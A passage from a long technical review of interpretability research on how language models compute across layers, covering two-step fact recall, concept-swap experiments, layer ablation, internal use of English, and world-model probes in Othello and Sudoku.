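Two kinds of relation depart from this pattern. When a relation has few possible answers, such as the gender of a first name, a map can succeed even if the answer isn't prominent. A map can also benefit from scoring only the first token. When asked which university people attended, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. Maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs did even worse than the lens predicted, because almost every subject has a different answer.

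### Two facts in a row

Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires two facts: that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such questions in six Llama and Pythia models. They left out questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as when it produced "Yoko Ono" from just "The spouse of Imagine is".

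To look for the unstated intermediate answer, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a stream vector into another prompt and prompts the model to describe what the vector represents. When a model answered correctly, they could decode the intermediate answer at the last token of "Imagine" in 46–75% of cases, and the final answer at the last position in 71–86%. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate answer first appeared around layer 8 on average and the final answer around layer 17.

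This order may explain why models fail on questions whose two parts they can answer separately. If the layers that store facts about spouses have already run by the time "John Lennon" is available, the model can no longer look up his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, in which they took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue. This corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

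A failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so some of the successes may be luck, and nobody could choose the right pair without already knowing the answer. The intermediate answer appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones in only four of the six models. Its late appearance is a plausible cause of many failures, but probably not all of them.

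*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same order in two-step experiments, with the intermediate available by layer 5 and the answer gaining probability only after that. The order seems less consistent in longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They found the expected order for two steps, but for four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, they could decode the final answer at the last position from layer 4.2 on average and the first intermediate at the subject's position only from layer 5.6.

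Liu and colleagues infer that models recall many candidate facts in parallel and select among them later. Another possibility is that some of the answers were easy to guess. Their main set contains questions where the model got the whole chain and every step right, but it could still have reached the final answer without using those steps.

### Replacing the intermediate

A model might not use an intermediate concept that researchers can decode. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore tests whether replacing the concept through a J-lens swap changes the model's answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows the unstated concept "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

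They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

As in the verbal-report experiments, they also derived vectors for the intermediate concepts without the lens, this time by averaging the residual stream over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They then swapped parts of these vectors in 90 two-step questions.

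| What they swapped | Answer changed to fit the replacement |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| Remainder of the averaged vectors | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space component held at its normal value | 6% |

The remainder contained at least 85% of the variance, so the small J-space component had a far greater effect relative to its size. Unlike in the verbal-report swaps, the model never outputs the concept that the vector represents.

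The model can also use a single vector to answer different questions. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which had appeared only weakly in the lens before the swaps. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words point in the wrong directions.

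### Do the intermediate and the answer share a direction?

These swaps might work even if the model takes no second step. If the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6", swapping the animals also swaps part of the answer. Nanda describes a subtler possibility in his review, in which a model represents a general "Frenchness" and adds a direction for capital cities to get "Paris", or a direction for countries to get "France". The model would then combine two clues in parallel instead of working out the country and then looking up its capital.

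Under either version, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two swaps in Sonnet 4.5, using trials where the swap had succeeded. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

Nanda finds this convincing for Anthropic's models. But in the Qwen replication, the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he examined. The 17% is a median, so individual prompts could still have shared directions.

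Swapping a concept at every position also doesn't show where the model uses it. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) changed one vector at a time in Gemma 3 4B. With the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they replaced "Texas" with "California" in the vector at "Dallas" after layer 21, and the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Across questions of this type, swaps at the city's position could redirect 92–98% of answers.

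The state or country was also readable at the last position, but the model did not use it there. Biran and colleagues had also decoded intermediate answers at the last position, and took this as a sign that these answers move there before the second step. In Gemma, the model seems to use the information at the city's position instead.

Zahedi and colleagues' tests on simpler questions show when J-lens swaps are reliable. Swapping a country at its own position produced the new country's capital 73% of the time, and swapping a product produced the new product's maker 45% of the time. Random changes of the same size succeeded at most 1% of the time. All swaps stopped working after about layer 22, when the information had already moved to later positions. This agrees with the extraction step that Geva and colleagues found.

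For antonyms and translations, J-lens swaps almost never worked, but copying the whole vector from a prompt with the new word worked in 80–88% of cases. The whole vector contained information that the J-lens vectors did not capture, so a failed swap is poor evidence that a model skips the intermediate step.

Another reason for failure is that the J-lens is limited to single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests a way around this limit with vectors for longer names. These vectors brought the answer for the replacement concept into the top ten in 28–61% of trials, depending on the model and the lens. Adding the new concept without removing the old one left more of the original answers unchanged, while removing the old one alone rarely produced the new answer.

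Changing one intermediate result may also leave later ones intact. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a model that accepts images was given an image of a national flag and answered questions about the country's capital. Replacing only the intermediate result for the country redirected some answers, but replacing those for both the country and the capital gave better control.

### Arithmetic and rhyme

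The order of steps is easier to check in arithmetic, because each intermediate result is a specific number. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. In the J-lens, 21 reached the top of the ranking about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last layers. All three numbers had begun to rise in the ranking together, so the steps overlap. Activation patching showed that each value affected the answer at about the depth where the lens found it, so the order is probably not an artefact of the lens.

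In one couplet, the model used a word internally before writing it. After the first line, "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead.

The change from "coming" to "morning" matters more than the new rhyme because it suggests the model chooses earlier words to suit the planned ending. However, the vector for "light" might also directly promote related words such as "morning", and one couplet isn't enough to rule this out. Neither the arithmetic nor the poetry test worked in the Qwen replication.

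### What works without the J-space

Some tasks use the same information without going through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages without naming their language, and gave it four kinds of task. In one example, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question.

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
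| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Yes, at an inserted French sentence | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, but it determined the result only in the first two. The researchers describe continuing a text and noticing an odd sentence as automatic, and answering questions about the language as flexible. But the swap did not change the passage's own positions, so the model could still have read the language from those positions when continuing the text.

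A test with line lengths closes part of this gap, because the swap covered every position. The model saw passages with line breaks at a regular width. When it continued the text, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed nothing. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number instead, the swap changed "F" to "S".

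The lens showed no number words during ordinary continuation, so the swap had almost nothing to change there. Together, these results show that the model can track and use a line's length without representing it as a number word, and that it produces the number word when a question calls for it.

Gurnee and colleagues used ablation to test the distinction on a wider range of tasks. At each position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed them from the residual stream over a band of layers. They kept any vector whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from outputting its answer. The ablation that covered the most layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero, but changed most predictions on ordinary text much less.

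They then tried fourteen tasks. Even the strongest ablation barely reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance on five of them: answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a given text, classifying sentiment and judging grammar. On seven others, its performance fell well below the normal level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. These were answering two-step questions, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions.

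Trivia questions are a poor fit for the distinction between automatic and flexible processing, because many ask for a single fact and the researchers count one-step recall as automatic. Multiple-choice questions also test factual knowledge, but they supply the possible answers. The ablation may therefore separate choosing an answer from producing one as much as it separates automatic from flexible processing. The researchers suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space. Under that definition, the ablation can sort tasks but can't confirm that the two kinds exist.

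The remaining two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, from GSM8K. Ablation did far more damage when Sonnet 4.5 had to answer immediately than when it wrote out its working. A written intermediate result becomes part of the text, so the model can read it at later positions without having to keep it in the J-space. The longer answers held up better, which is evidence against the idea that ablation merely harms long answers because errors have more chances to accumulate in them.

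## What do early, middle and late layers do?

In the recall experiments, early MLPs added information about a subject, and attention in later layers carried the relevant part to the end of the prompt. Other researchers have asked whether layers at different depths generally have different roles. Most of them delete, swap or skip whole layers and compare the effects at different depths.

### Deleting and swapping layers

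Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and, in separate tests, swapped two neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of ordinary text, the altered models generally kept 72–95% of the original's prediction accuracy, and deeper models kept more. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the order of neighbouring layers seems to matter less than their presence.

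The first layer was an exception, because removing it made the models spread their probability over many tokens. Belrose and colleagues had also found that only this layer was crucial. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token. Lad and colleagues therefore regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers also broke the Pythia models, but not GPT-2.

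They propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine tokens into words and names | Heads attend more to the previous five tokens than later heads do |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about meaning and context | Probes become more accurate, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidates for the next token | From about the midpoint, many neurons promote particular tokens |
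| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates and leftover information | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

"Ensembling" means that many components contribute to the prediction of the next token. To test this, the researchers trained probes on 32 neurons to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that used several neurons did better than any probe on a single neuron. Ensembling would also explain why deleting a layer does so little harm, since it removes only some of the contributions.

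The stages overlap, and different kinds of token may go through them at different depths, which measurements averaged over many tokens would not show. Averages can also hide large damage to a few difficult predictions. In earlier studies, models with layers removed or reordered still performed well on most tasks but not on mathematics.

### Do later layers compute anything new?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, worked mainly with mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, they measured the length of the vector each layer adds to the residual stream, relative to the length of the stream itself. This ratio drops sharply around the middle of the network and rises again only in the last few layers. Before the midpoint, most layers add vectors that point partly against the existing stream, which erases some of it. After the midpoint, layers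 mostly reinforce it.

They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's write to the residual stream changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later writes substantially, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the prediction at the current position. When they skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later positions, skipping most layers in the second half had almost no effect. The logit lens's predictions also begin to approach the model's final prediction at about the midpoint.

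Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines next-token probabilities. This broadly agrees with the last two stages that Lad and colleagues propose, but it makes those stages look wasteful, because they use half the network to adjust probabilities when a useful answer depends on the few most likely tokens.

One study calculated the average depth of the layers that influence later tokens, weighting each layer by its influence. This average did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. If models solved problems step by step through their layers, they should use late layers more for harder problems, which would raise the average. The study used only 20 examples per level, so it could have missed a small increase.

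Two-step recall is consistent with this result, because both answers that Biran and colleagues decoded in Llama 2 13B first appeared, on average, in the first half of the network. The arithmetic example from Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to reconcile with it, because the intermediate results topped the J-lens ranking only in the last third of the network. Opus may use its layers differently from Llama, but one example isn't enough to show that.

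Csordás and colleagues also asked what a larger model does with its extra layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The researchers infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps, but it may also compute things that even the best map fails to predict.

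Training seems to affect how much depth a model uses. Small models trained from scratch on mathematics did use deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layer weights at several depths, so knowledge available to early layers is also available to later ones.

### What layers produce only together

Skipping a layer mixes two effects: the loss of its own write and the changes in what later layers write. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate the second effect. Let h be the stream before two neighbouring layers, and let g₁ and g₂ be the functions that give their writes. The joint effect is

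δ = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

This is the second layer's write after the first has run, minus what it would have written without the first.

Take a stream with a single number, h = 2. The first layer always adds 2, and the second adds max(0, h − 1).

| Layers that run | Resulting stream |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| First only | 4 |
| Second only | 3 |
| Both | 7 |

The stream starts at 2. One layer alone brings it to 4 and the other alone brings it to 3, so adding their separate effects would bring it to 5. Together they bring it to 7, so the joint effect is 2. We can also calculate this as 7 − 4 − 3 + 2, and the same method works for more layers. To find the effect that requires all three of three layers, we take the result of running all three, subtract the result for each pair, add the result for each single layer, and subtract the original stream.

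Kim and Lim divide the size of the joint effect by the size of the last layer's actual write. In the example, the second layer writes 3, so the ratio is 2/3. The ratio can exceed 1 because the joint effect and the rest of the write may point in opposing directions, so it isn't a share of the write.

They tracked this ratio during the training of seven models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. For pairs of layers, the ratio rose from 0.30–0.43 at the earliest checkpoint to 0.52–0.80 at the end. For groups of six layers, it rose from at most 0.07 to 0.37–1.40. So trained layers do not act as a series of independent refinements.

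To test whether the joint effects matter, the researchers subtracted them from the stream and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In Pythia 6.9B, removing the joint effect of three layers multiplied perplexity by 809 on average, while removing a random vector of the same size only doubled it. Removing the joint effect raised perplexity more than removing the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size, but sometimes only slightly. In the 7-billion-parameter model Amber, removing the joint effect of three layers multiplied perplexity by 1.8, compared with 1.05 for the random vector.

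Two layers can have a large joint effect without performing a new step of reasoning. Patrawala and colleagues found that many layers partly cancel what the previous layer wrote. If the second layer writes −0.2 times whatever the first one wrote, that correction counts as a joint effect. Normalisation also adds to the joint effect, because the first layer's write changes the divisor for the second layer's input.

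The results are also compatible with layers in the second half of the network depending less on one another. In six of the seven models, the block of four neighbouring layers with the strongest joint effects was early in the network, but in Amber it was near the end. The measurements cover only groups of up to six neighbouring layers, so they could miss a late layer that depends on a much earlier one.

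### Abstract rules in the middle

If late layers mostly refine predictions, earlier layers should do much of the abstract work. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, using sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but no words. They trained a probe on one vocabulary to recognise six such patterns from a layer's write, then tested it on the other.

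The probe transferred best in the middle layers of Qwen3 8B. At about the same depth, the word the model was reading became harder to identify from what each layer wrote to the residual stream. The middle layers therefore write information about the pattern in a form that does not depend on specific words, while the outer layers stay closer to the input.

The researchers also sorted attention heads into those that mainly combine information and those that mainly preserve it. They based this on how the output lengths of two heads, taken together or separately, relate to their lengths at the next generated token. The combining heads were most common in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, removing combining heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing preserving heads reduced it least.

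The order of these results supports the classification, although output length is a crude summary of what a head writes. The same overall pattern appeared in five models from three families. The deletion tests, in which removing a middle layer did little harm, used ordinary text, whereas this study used mathematics and symbolic patterns. The findings need not conflict, because losing a middle layer may hardly affect most words and still disrupt a calculation.

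### The layers of the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different depths. The J-space seems to carry meaningful content from about 38% of the way through the network to about 92%. Four measures change at or near these boundaries:

| Measure | Before 38% | 38–92% | After 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly increasing | Rising steeply |
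| How strongly the scores single out a few words | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less strongly |
| How often nearby positions share a top word | Little more than by chance | Often | Approaching chance again |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors span | Small | Large | Larger still |

In the middle band, the same concepts persist across several tokens. The boundaries between bands may look sharper than they are because the researchers sampled only 25 layers. In some models, the change is more gradual.

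Gurnee and colleagues warn that all four measures depend on the J-lens. The early gap could therefore be a fault of the lens. To check the 38% boundary without it, they gave the model words that were partly one country and partly another. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two embeddings:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

They increased α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the resulting stream vector x had moved from the vector for country B, x_B, towards the one for country A, x_A:

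share = (x − x_B)·(x_A − x_B) / |x_A − x_B|²

In early layers, this share rose smoothly with α, so a mixture with 30% of country A gave a share of roughly 0.3. From about 38% of the way through the network, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them as α increased, because the model had resolved the mixture to one country.

This is good evidence that something changes at that depth, although normal text never contains such mixtures. Earlier layers may still contain concepts the model could name. When the input was a single country, its name began to appear in the lens after only a few layers.

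The change that Csordás and colleagues found at Llama's midpoint falls inside this band, but both findings can be right, because a concept at 70% depth can affect the next token even if later positions no longer use it.

### Do models work in English?

The words that appear in the middle layers are often English, even when neither the prompt nor the answer is. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) studied this in Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" ("flower") into the Chinese 花. The paper used the logit lens because a tuned lens, which learns to predict the final output, could have hidden an English stage.

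In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither language stood out in the first 40. The English word was more probable than the Chinese word from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words because of the training data. They do not conclude that the model translates into English and back. In a small example of how this could happen, the first coordinate of the stream represents the concept of a flower, and the second represents the output language, with positive values for Chinese and negative ones for English. If the unembedding vectors are (0.8, −0.6) for "flower" and (0.6, 0.8) for 花, then the concept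 alone, (1, 0), is closer to "flower".

| Stream | Logit of "flower" | Logit of 花 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only: (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Concept and Chinese: (1, 1) | 0.2 | 1.4 |

In the first row, "flower" wins although the stream contains nothing about English.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports a similar sequence using both patching and the logit lens. English and the Latin script become prominent at layer 16, while Cyrillic and Chinese script rise only from layer 24. The paper interprets the earlier rise as the model defaulting to English and other well-represented languages before it commits to the target language.

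English may also dominate because of how a lens scores words. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with a method that doesn't use the vocabulary. This method represents each language as a cluster of residual stream vectors and checks which cluster a new vector resembles. On the same vectors, the logit lens identified English more often, while the cluster method more often identified the language of the prompt. This difference was smaller in the most multilingual models.

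The cluster method is also biased, because it learns from vectors labelled by their input language. Bayazit and colleagues can't tell which method is right, because there is no independent record of the language a model uses internally.

Even the J-lens's top words depend on the language of the text used to build it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) built one J-lens from English text and another from Chinese text for the model Ministral 3 8B. Their top words differed on 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1–10% for two lenses built from different texts in the same language. An English top word may therefore come from the lens's English text as much as from the model.

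The intermediate language need not be English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found mostly Japanese words from the early layers onward in CAT-Thinking, a model trained on Japanese, and many Chinese words in Qwen3. These findings come from inspecting logit-lens readings by hand, so they are only suggestive.

Similar vectors for different languages are also weak evidence of shared concepts. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, averaged the residual stream over each sentence and compared the averages across translations. In the middle layers of Qwen3 8B, the cosine similarity between English and every other language was close to 0.9, even for Guarani and Jinghpaw, which the model translates very poorly. The distances between tokens within a sentence did separate such low-resource languages from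 the others.

An intervention avoids some of these problems. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" along with the Chinese answer, 大 ("big"). When the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for the two English words with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"), still in Chinese.

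The directions labelled with English words therefore affected a Chinese answer, which scoring bias alone can't explain. But this was a single prompt, and the directions may not be specific to English. If the vectors for "big" and 大 overlap in those layers because the words express the same concept, swapping either vector could change the answer.

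## Do models trained on games and simple processes represent the world behind the data?

Researchers have no independent record of which language a model uses internally, so claims about it are hard to check. In games and other artificial worlds, however, a short program can compute the true state after every token, such as the position of every piece on a board, and researchers can compare that state with what they find in the residual stream. They also control the training data, so they know that it contains only moves and no board states.

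### Probes and control tasks

The usual tool for this comparison is a linear probe. For a stream vector x and a property with several possible values, it computes

p(x) = softmax(Wx + b)

W has one row for each value, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b on examples with known answers, while the model's own weights stay fixed. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of neurons between x and the scores.

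High accuracy doesn't prove that the model has computed the property. If the stream contained only a list of the moves so far, a sufficiently large probe could replay the game and work out the board itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In a control task, each word gets a random label, and the same kind of probe has to learn these labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

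selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy. If it also reaches 92% when trained on random labels, it is good at memorising, and the 97% is weak evidence about the model. The 97% would be better evidence if the probe reached only 70% on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang call this gap selectivity, and found that it was larger for linear probes than for nonlinear ones with similar part-of-speech accuracy.

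Control tasks have their own weakness, because they rely on the assumption that only the probe can supply the random labels. Each label depends on the word, which the stream usually identifies, so the stream already contains part of what the probe needs. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests had pointed to the opposite. For games, researchers have mostly used a simpler baseline, the same probe trained on a network with random weights.

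### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times after it is placed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and nothing in the input shows how the squares are arranged. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another model on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games with the fourth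 opening was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Probe | Network with random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did barely better than the linear one on the random network, so it could not compute the board from the moves alone. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board nonlinearly.

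To test whether the model uses this representation, they changed the stream at the last position step by step until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They repeated this in each layer from the fourth onward. They then compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the changed board and counted the wrong and missing moves. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the change. On boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. These boards are the harder test because the model cannot have learned its responses to them from similar games.

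In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model represents the board linearly after all. They relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe on the same model reached 99.6% accuracy.

Linear probes failed with the old labels because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe would need a score am + bt + c that is positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two positive scores add up to 2c, and so do the two negative scores, so c would have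 to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe can combine m and t to get the colour, and the one that Li and colleagues used did this step itself.

The new labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players. Some attention heads attend only to the player's own moves, and others only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) independently found the same encoding, even in a model with a single layer.

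A linear representation is easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream in every layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the earlier step-by-step method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors.

They also traced part of how the model builds its representation of the board. A square stops being empty once someone plays there, so attention heads in the first layer can identify occupied squares just by copying earlier moves to the current position in the sequence. After those heads have run, a probe can tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

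The model's representation of the board does not explain every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, the opposite of what they expected. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the model may have a shortcut that doesn't require the whole board. Editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, which suggests that the model uses both the board and the shortcut.

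Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and also concluded that such models can learn the board.

### Several sets of rules in one model

Ordinary text comes from many processes with different rules. To see how one network copes with that, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers with the same number of layers as Othello-GPT on equal mixtures of two games. They paired ordinary Othello with three variants:

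- In NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a move only has to be next to one of the player's own discs.
- Iago has the ordinary rules, but its tokens stand for different squares.

The models largely shared one board representation across games. Editing the board in NoMidFlip or DelFlank worked almost as well with directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello as with directions from a probe trained on that game. The Othello and Iago probe directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03, but this rose to 0.98 after the best possible rotation. Random directions reach only 0.68 after such a rotation. A single rotation of the residual stream, applied in any layer but the last, also made the model continue an ordinary Othello game with the corresponding Iago moves.

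Sharing one board representation between games is a problem when the same moves lead to different boards, as happens with many sequences that are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip. The best prediction for these sequences gives weight to the legal moves of both games. Chawla and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 4 writes information about which game is being played, almost entirely on squares where the two boards differ. One attention head in layer 5 passes this information on.

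They steered these components on sequences that were still ambiguous, and looked at moves legal in only one of the games. Ordinary Othello's share of the probability on those moves was 48% before steering. Steering in one direction raised it to 68%, and steering in the other lowered it to 1%. Disabling the components raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. An average over all moves would have made the components look unimportant, because the model's overall performance hardly changed, with 96.4% of the probability still going to legal moves, down from 99.9%.

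DelFlank differs so much from Othello that a sequence of moves almost never stays legal in both games for long. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in both at move 10. On such sequences, the model treats the game as ordinary Othello. By layer 5, a probe for the ordinary board is about 99% accurate, while one for the DelFlank board is only 67% accurate. So a model may keep representations of two worlds or drop one, depending on how often training required both. Chawla and colleagues tested only pairs of games and one size of model.

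### Sudoku

A model can organise its representation of the world differently from how a person would draw it. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions of 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, where each token places one digit in one cell. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles completely.

Probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded 80% accuracy. In the middle layers, probes detected perfectly whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box, and which digits could still go in an empty cell. A digit can go in an empty cell only if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, and a linear probe can detect this by adding three signals. The same signals don't determine the digit in a cell. If 7 is present in the row, column and box, the cell may contain that 7, or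 it may be empty while other cells contain 7s.

The angles between the probes' directions support this account. Suppose the direction for "7 is possible here" is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the row, column and box. Two cells that share only a row have one of these three directions in common, so the cosine similarity between their directions should be 1/3. If they share a row and a box, it should be 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65.

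They patched these directions to test whether the model uses them. For 300 boards, they took the stream before the model placed a digit in a cell and replaced its values along three probe directions, those for that digit in the cell's row, column and box. The new values came from one step later, when the digit was in place, so the patched stream represented the digit as already present in all three. Patching in the middle layers changed the model's top prediction in more than 99% of cases.

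That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because a board often has several correct next moves and even a moderate drop in one move's logit can put another first. The top prediction also changed in 95–99% of cases when the researchers patched the earliest layers, where the code for rows, columns and boxes had not yet formed. The size of the effect is more informative. The placement's logit fell by up to about 25 when they patched the middle layers, compared with 9–15 for the earliest ones. Part of that drop may be a direct effect of the patch on the logit, because the unembedding vectors are also organised by row, column and box. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they relied on a single patching method.

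Their account of the last step is stronger because it includes a control. They found 91 neurons in the final MLP that fire when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell. Each raises the logits of all nine digits for that cell by about 3. The correct digit nearly always has the highest of these logits already, so the model predicts it. On boards with two such cells, disabling the neurons for one cell lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59 and slightly raised the logit for the other cell.

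### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, but in many other processes the observations leave the state uncertain. The best a predictor can do then is keep a probability for each possible state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether transformers do this.

They used hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. For each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting x and moving to state j, starting from state i. If the row vector η contains the current probabilities of the hidden states, seeing x changes them to

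η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

Take two hidden states, A and B, each with probability 0.5. A emits a certain symbol with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. After each symbol, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9. If we see the symbol, the probability that A emitted it is

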